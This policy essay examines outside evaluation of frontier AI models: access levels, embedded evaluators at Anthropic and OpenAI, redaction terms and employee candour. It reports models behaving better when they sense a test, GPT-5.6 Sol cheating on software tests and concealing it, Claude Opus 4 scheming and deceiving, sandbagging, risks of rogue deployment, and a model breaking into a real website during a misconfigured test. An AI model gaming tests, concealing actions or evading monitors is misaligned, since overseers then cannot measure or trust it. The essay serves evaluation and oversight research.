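It also matters whether evaluators can see the company's own safeguards. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system. It also reports that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Nobody could have learned this by questioning a finished model.

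The AI Security Institute suggests testing whenever the risk may have risen, such as when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks. Under this approach, a released model may need retesting even if the model itself hasn't changed, because its developer has connected it to new tools or outside researchers have found ways to get better performance from it.

Late tests are still necessary because the public will use the final checkpoint. Further training can add abilities or change behaviour, so a good result from an earlier version may not apply to the final one.

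### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Models looked for files with names such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. The 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from a different measure, so it does not extend this trend.

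Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to see whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. They counted covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Removing the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

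If the first comparison is a fair guide, a test that left o3's reasoning unedited would have found only a little over half as many covert actions as o3 took when it wasn't thinking about tests. The true effect could be larger, because o3 may have suspected a test without writing it down, and editing its reasoning would not remove that suspicion. It could also be smaller, because the edits may have changed o3's behaviour in other ways.

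Models seem to commonly suspect that they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness it stated. A newer method, which translates internal activity into sentences, found signs of this awareness 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it. An evaluator who could read only the model's written reasoning would have missed nearly all of this.

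A model that rarely mentions tests is therefore hard to interpret. Apollo Research had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, which would make Apollo's other results more trustworthy, or it may have recognised them just as often without writing it down, which would make those results less trustworthy. The written reasoning can't show which explanation is right. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked for deeper investigation of both evaluation awareness and concealed reasoning.

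### What each kind of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time available. An evaluator can have plenty of one and very little of another.

An evaluator who can use only the public product learns how it responds to ordinary users. If it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could explain it without the developer's safeguards. Limits on the number of requests may also keep the sample too small to support a conclusion. This testing can begin only after the model is on the market.

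Access before release lets the evaluator report problems before the public can use the model, and a version without safeguards helps show whether the model refuses a dangerous task or can't do it. If that version fails after a serious attempt to make it succeed, the released version probably can't do the task either. If it succeeds, safety depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator should concentrate on breaking them. With the model's raw chain of thought, the evaluator can also find signs that the model held back on purpose or copied an answer instead of working it out. Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only the model's input and output text.

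Grey-box access gives the evaluator a partial view inside the model. This can include log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. By the calculation in the previous section, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can feed the model that answer once and calculate how likely the model was to give it. This works for short answers that the evaluator can write down beforehand, so it is little help with an agent that works for hours.

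An evaluator with white-box access can read all of the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model, or train it further. Fine-tuning is useful against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. If a little training suddenly improves performance, the model probably had the skill already. The evaluator can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Nobody can yet be sure that such a method removes every cue a model uses to recognise a test.

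An evaluator with complete access to the model still can't see what the company did with it. Training records can show whether training rewarded deception, and logs can show what the model did in use and whether anyone was monitoring it. Interviews provide information that nobody wrote down, such as why a team abandoned a test.

| What the evaluator has | What it can reasonably conclude | What remains open |
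|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the product responds to ordinary users | What the model could do without safeguards |
| The unreleased model, with and without safeguards | A minimum for the model's abilities, and how much depends on the safeguards | Whether the model held back |
| Its raw reasoning as well | Whether the model wrote about cheating, holding back or being in a test | What the model did not write |
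| Its internal activity, and the right to fine-tune it | Whether hidden skills or unspoken awareness affected the results | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Training records, logs and staff interviews | Whether the developer's claims fit its own evidence | What the developer did not record or show |

#### Two scales for grading an evaluation

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine model access and information, partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

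| Level | Access | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

AL1 supports basic assurance and can expose some vulnerabilities. AL2 allows more targeted tests, and AL3 probably gives the most accurate picture of the risk. Under the last entry in the table, an evaluation meant to constrain a release would normally call for AL3, because the release decision depends on it. The access METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol was generous but did not include the model's internals.

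A single level can also hide uneven access. An evaluator with six months of internal logs but no access to the model's activations fits none of the three levels, yet could learn things about a company's monitoring that white-box testing would not reveal. A report should therefore list what the evaluator could access instead of giving only a level.

The other scale measures how much confidence an audit justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with continuing evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer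 tried to deceive the auditor.

An audit at the bottom of this scale can support conclusions only about certain systems during a certain period. It can't guarantee what the company will do after the auditors leave, or rule out that the company misled them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic sabotage report in 2025, it had to assume for many claims that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it thought its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Most of the evaluations covered so far rely on similar trust, and so do readers who accept their findings. That trust may be reasonable when the developer is cooperative.

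### When wide access still gives a weak answer

METR had wide access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not robustly measure its ability on long tasks, because the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes the model exploiting bugs in the test environment, extracting hidden solutions and then trying to conceal what it had done.

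Neither way of scoring the cheating is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. But it might have solved the task if it had found no shortcut, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the cheating as success also produced an estimate beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out. Access to the model's internals might have helped METR identify the cheating, but METR would still have needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on.

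Transformer reports that METR took some comfort from the episode because OpenAI had itself detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, which suggested that it could catch catastrophic misalignment. The detection is some evidence of that, but the misbehaviour was fairly overt, so it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that cheated carefully.

METR's staff spent weeks with extensive internal data to study AI-driven research at Anthropic. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic describes the aim of deep access as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. Closing that gap doesn't resolve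 questions that the company can't answer itself.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that reviewers need expertise in the system they are assessing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

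She also warned about the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and managing its work. A weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who uses poor software may underestimate what users will achieve. OpenAI makes a similar point and recommends that an evaluation report specify which claim the test was designed to examine. This is good advice for evaluators with any level of access, because readers learn very little from "We had full access and found nothing alarming" unless the evaluator also says what it looked for and what it would have counted as alarming.

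None of this is a reason to show evaluators less. An outsider can find flaws in a published argument, but needs the developer's evidence to determine the right conclusion. With extensive non-public data, METR could judge for itself whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold, as well as criticise Anthropic's reasoning about automated research.

### From separate tests to evaluators inside the company

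METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes evaluations that moved away from testing a single model before its launch. METR assessed the participating companies' (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) internal use of AI between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they were about to release anything.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its public report, but they had no right to approve that report as a whole. METR also drew on its own tests of public models and on an exercise in which one of its staff had attacked Anthropic's monitoring from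 inside the company.

METR organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. Testing a single model could not have supported METR's conclusion, because opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring.

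The pilot's largest weakness was that any company could leave silently before approving its information for the report. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The exit clause probably made companies more willing to join, which is useful in a first attempt. But a company that disliked its private report could have been left out of the public report without explanation, so future versions should at least name every company that starts.

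#### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face hack became public, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Both companies then signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

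Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They examine Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment. METR publishes its own findings, subject to redactions.

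The comparison with risk assessment teams implies a maximum level of access for METR as well as a minimum. If Anthropic's managers keep something from their own risk staff, METR may not see it either. Six people also can't follow everything that happens in a company of thousands, so METR has to choose what to examine. Unlike in earlier work, it can change that choice when a conversation or document points to something unexpected.

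#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to work on before it chose any for its embedded programme. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas and seven principles. The agreements that followed in November are narrower than METR's with Anthropic, and each evaluator works on its own subject.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to assess, which Mowshowitz reproduces: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems,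 records of flagged behaviour and access to researchers who can explain them. The claims are more specific than developers usually offer, so Apollo can contradict them.

METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and training transcripts, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. They have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

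Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one purely internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

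Goodfire's role is closer to contract work. Its embedded researchers will study the internal activity of OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

#### How far this is from being an employee

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) collected the main objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

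OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Both sides describe the same agreements accurately, but the critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots and hopes OpenAI will use them as a step toward something better.

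Limited access matters less when the evaluator is answering a narrow question. Transluce can probably judge a set of alignment tests without reading anyone's Slack messages. The restrictions do more damage when the evaluation's agenda leaves out an important problem. An engineer might mention over lunch, or complain in a chat channel, that a monitor keeps failing, months before the problem appears in any document written for the evaluator.

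The rule about unapproved employees is the most worrying, because it prevents someone with a concern from raising it with Apollo privately. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Even if that is true, other employees may now hesitate to approach an outsider when the company will know.

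### Why developers limit access

Some limits on access protect the public as well as the developer. An evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, or it could leak to someone who would. Detailed knowledge of how the safeguards work would help anyone trying to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can reveal commercial secrets, because researchers have used them to work out the size and structure of a model. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another. This could happen with METR, which now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

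Outside organisations have security problems. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator's mistake can also do harm without an attacker. OpenAI describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which models were supposed to break into a fictional target in a simulated environment. Someone had misconfigured the environment, so the models could reach the public internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model broke into the real site and used login details it found.

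*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions from the developer. If those questions get into training data, a later model may do well on the test without being any safer or less capable of harm. Embedding could make keeping them secret harder, since evaluators who work on the developer's machines may reveal what they are looking for and how.

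Several of these risks have practical remedies. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to secure remote evaluations that go beyond asking the model questions. An interface can let evaluators run approved experiments on a model's internals without letting them copy it. For documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as reading rooms on the developer's premises, accounts that expire and logs of which files each person opened. They also recommend a dedicated contact at the developer, because supervising outsiders takes staff time. Apollo Research suggests that an independent party can inspect sensitive training records and report only its conclusion, which gives outsiders some assurance.

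Security is a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops in a company office, but a much weaker reason to control whom they talk to. OpenAI's assessors can receive source code, training data and unreleased checkpoints when their work requires it. An assessor trusted with that material is unlikely to become a serious security risk by talking to an engineer without approval. Protecting employees' privacy or keeping half-informed remarks out of a report would be better reasons, but an agreement could deal with both by restricting what the evaluator may quote.

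The most useful rule for negotiating access is what Apollo Research calls access parity. If the developer's own evaluators used a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. Evaluators then don't have to name every tool in advance, which is difficult for outsiders who don't know what exists. Parity helps less where the developer's own tests are weak, so the contract should also let evaluators request more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Such a list takes almost no effort to keep, and it lets readers check whether an evaluator that found nothing had been able to look.

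## Who controls what the evaluator publishes

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw normally tells the developer first. If the developer fixes it, nobody else needs to know straight away. Publication matters when the developer disagrees, delays or decides to accept the risk. Pressure then has to come from the board, a regulator, customers or the press, who can't act on a finding they don't know about.

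A true adverse finding can be lost in several ways before it reaches readers. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the evaluator to mention it. The developer may have the right to approve the text, or to delete the evidence that makes the finding convincing. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften the finding or leave it out. An employee who knew about the flaw may never have told the evaluator. Readers can sometimes see that something was deleted, but they have no way to notice softened wording or information the evaluator never received.

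METR has been unusually frank about why its wording was gentle. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, on its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question.

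An evaluator is right to leave out claims it can't defend, provided it holds flattering claims to the same standard. The missing comparisons between the four companies are a bigger loss, because a regulator would want to know which had the weakest monitoring, and few outsiders could judge that as well as METR. Journal reviewers may feel a similar pressure, since those who sign their reviews recommend rejection less often.

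### Four agreements compared

| Agreement (2026) | What the company can remove | Limit on its reasons | What the evaluator discloses about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and four companies, *Frontier Risk Report* | Non-public information about itself, but it can't veto the report | None stated | Removals that METR judges highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Anything based on non-public information, including conclusions | Informal understanding that OpenAI checks only for confidential material | METR described the terms and reported that no conclusion changed |
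| METR and Anthropic, research acceleration | Any non-public information in the text | None stated | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo and OpenAI, embedded pilot | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Not "simply because a finding is unfavorable" | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

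The terms have not improved steadily. The companies in the pilot got a draft a week before publication, but their approval was not required, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. A few months later, OpenAI's legal and communications staff again had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol, except for the parts that depended on public information.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, set the clearest limit on a company's reasons for requesting redactions. OpenAI may request them to protect confidential information, but not merely because it dislikes a finding. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert controls and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

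That limit is hard to enforce. Almost all the evidence an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so a company that wants to hide something embarrassing can nearly always give another reason. In its short summary of the terms, Apollo does not mention who settles the dispute if it thinks a request is unjustified. Apollo can still cite the rule when it objects, and the rule is much better than a legal right to block conclusions.

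Apollo's rule on staff statements is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can publish it. If nobody kept logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

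This rule is defensible because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody wrote down, which outsiders are also least likely to learn any other way. Asking for an attestation also alerts the company that someone talked, and if only three people knew about the monitor, the company can probably guess who.

### Reading a report with gaps in it

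Unless an evaluator is allowed to disclose redactions, readers can't tell whether a company removed evidence or the evidence never existed. Even a short list of redactions helps. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust him on that, but they knew roughly what was missing.

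General assurances are less informative. At the top of the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its key claims. The text does not note these removals. They may not affect the conclusions, but they leave readers with less material for judging whether METR was right.

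A gap can itself be evidence. In an invented example, 20% of the confidential evidence in evaluation reports is bad for the company, which removes 60% of the bad evidence and 30% of the good. The share of removed evidence that is bad is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33

Readers should worry more when they see a gap than when they don't, even though two thirds of gaps hide good news. If the company withheld evidence regardless of whether it was flattering, the share of gaps hiding bad news would stay at 20%, and readers could infer nothing about the missing evidence from a gap.

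Readers don't have to guess like this if the evaluator can say whether the unpublished evidence made it more or less concerned. But they still can't check how strong that evidence was or whether another expert would have interpreted it the same way.

Evaluators can also check the redactions in a developer's own risk report, which readers of the public version cannot do. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of its 2025 sabotage report, and METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a version of Anthropic's February 2026 report with five passages that the public could not read, and a separate document with some of the evidence behind Anthropic's claims.

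### The missing evidence about Anthropic's research

In its November 2026 study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

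Most of the public case depends on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably doubt that progress had doubled.

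METR's judgement also relied on evidence that readers can't see. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but some of the evidence it used to weigh AI against other explanations is secret. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, because whether the acceleration will continue matters more than its exact size in October.

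The adverse finding remained public despite the redactions. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic added that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

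METR was able to publish its view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company set on removing everything embarrassing would have tried to stop publication. Within days, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited its expectations for future models.

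#### Was Anthropic's reason good enough?

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

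The reason for the deletions is credible. Rivals would want to know what makes Anthropic's research faster, and a report that helped them accelerate would worsen the danger METR was studying. The reason is also very convenient, because it could apply to nearly all the detailed evidence on this subject. Outsiders can't check whether each deletion was necessary.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents. Outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress than company employees do, could help set standards if they had more of the facts. Published evidence also lets others judge the evaluators. If evaluators released only verdicts, outsiders would struggle to notice when a company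 had chosen an overly friendly evaluator.

These arguments are strongest for evidence about safeguards. If Anthropic discovers that a monitor misses a certain kind of attack, it is probably good for OpenAI to learn this once Anthropic has fixed the problem. The arguments are weaker for evidence about how to train better models sooner. A contract could reasonably give developers broad rights to redact training methods and much narrower rights to redact failures of safety measures.

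Someone bound to secrecy could also read what the public can't. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could do much of the same job without Congress by reading METR's unredacted report and publishing whether it agrees with the conclusions and the redactions.

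### When employees are afraid to talk

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on, but did not reveal what the information was.

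ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a public letter and posts on X in which the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

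OpenAI denied this on 9 October, saying an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule in good faith while doing an assigned job.

The effect on other OpenAI employees doesn't depend much on who was right. They have heard from Korbak that he lost his job over how he talked to an evaluator, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what he did wrong. Cautious employees who can't tell what is forbidden will also avoid things that are allowed. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the communications about their dismissal had already chilled open disagreement about safety, but nobody has measured whether this happened.

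Evaluators lose a lot if employees stop being candid. In METR's interviews at Anthropic, one researcher said that with AI's help, people now tested far more of the ideas that had not seemed worth a day or two of programming. METR would have struggled to learn this from benchmark scores. Employees also know which documents to ask for, and permission to see any file is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know the file exists.

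Whistleblower law only partly fills this gap. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so the developer has to protect its staff itself by telling them in writing what they may discuss and promising not to punish honest answers. The evaluator can report how many people it asked to interview, how many declined and whether a manager was present. A sudden rise in refusals would be worth publishing even if nobody explained it.

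### Researchers without a contract

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer don't need its permission to publish, but they can lose their accounts or face legal threats for running the tests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers had policies that fully protected outside safety research. The companies' terms often prohibited such work, including attempts to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. Yet many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

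Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a safe harbour in which developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws, or suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. People who look for security holes in ordinary software already have comparable protection through company policies, established customs for disclosing flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

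A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and an account that asks a model for help with a cyberattack looks much the same whether its owner plans to report the answer or use it. Developers could have a university or other independent body vet researchers beforehand, though this would exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them.

The protection still depends mainly on developers' goodwill. In October 2024, the US government declined to exempt this kind of research from a copyright rule against bypassing technical protections. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but developers can choose whether to adopt it.

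Models with downloadable weights avoid part of the problem, because a developer can't suspend a copy running on someone else's computer. The three evaluations on METR's list that had no company involvement all tested downloadable models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. For closed models, even a perfect safe harbour would cover only testing of what a customer can access, so it would not have exposed the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates.

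### A publication clause

The following clause is for an evaluator with access to confidential material. It assumes that the developer has legitimate secrets but will sometimes be tempted to keep other information confidential too.

- **Who may ask.** One named person in the developer's legal or security team makes all the requests. The communications and product teams have no say. The evaluator sends a draft, and the developer has ten working days to request removals. After that, the evaluator may publish.
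- **Grounds.** Each request identifies a passage and gives one of four reasons: it contains a trade secret that a competitor could use, it would help someone attack a system or cause serious harm, it would expose private information about a person, or the law forbids publication. Embarrassment, loss of sales and disagreement with the evaluator are not grounds.
- **What stays in.** The developer can't remove the evaluator's conclusions, its level of confidence, its description of the access it had, or the list of questions it couldn't answer. Where possible, the developer suggests a substitute for the evidence it wants removed, such as a range in place of an exact figure.
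- **Disputes.** The evaluator has two working days to accept or contest each request. An independent reviewer, whom both sides chose and paid when they signed the contract, decides contested requests within five more. The reviewer has enough technical knowledge to judge whether a detail would really help a competitor.
- **Disclosure.** For every removal, the evaluator publishes its place in the report, the ground, whether any conclusion depends on it, and whether it made the evaluator more or less concerned. If the developer ends the evaluation early, the evaluator may publish that fact and the date.
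- **Employees.** Staff may speak to the evaluator without a manager present, and the developer may not punish them for honest answers within the agreed subjects. The evaluator may publish an unconfirmed statement without naming its source if it labels the statement as unconfirmed and includes the developer's reply.
- **Other readers.** A second evaluator or a government body, bound to the same secrecy, receives the unredacted report on the day the public version appears.

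The whole process takes up to seventeen working days, which is too long when a model is about to launch. For a pre-deployment evaluation, the evaluator should be able to publish a one-page statement of its conclusions on the day of release and add the evidence later. If it finds something urgent, it should tell the developer's chief executive and board the same day.

A removal notice can be as short as "We removed one table as a trade secret. The table made us more concerned, and our estimate of how often the monitor fails depends on it." That is enough for a regulator to know which table to ask for, and it gives competitors almost no information.

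Developers will probably resist the independent reviewer and the rule on employees most. An evaluator who can't get the whole clause should insist first on control of its own conclusions and on the right to disclose removals. A developer that controls the conclusions can stop an adverse finding from appearing at all, and if the evaluator can't disclose removals, a report that lost its most important evidence can look complete.

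## Whether findings change the release decision

A developer can read an adverse finding, let the evaluator publish it in full, and release the model anyway. Developers have fixed safeguards and rewritten reports after outside findings, but no leading developer appears to have announced that it cancelled or delayed a release because an outside evaluator objected.

Developers sometimes hold models back. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the general public. Neither company publicly attributed its decision to an outside evaluator.

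### Changes to models and safeguards

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in situations where deception would help the model reach a goal. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic reported this advice in the system card when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic released a later version of the model than the one Apollo tested. Anthropic wrote that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, that its own staff had seen similar behaviour, and that the company had since largely fixed the problem. Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought many of the model's schemes would have failed in practice. But the system card does not report that Apollo retested the final version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix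 had worked.

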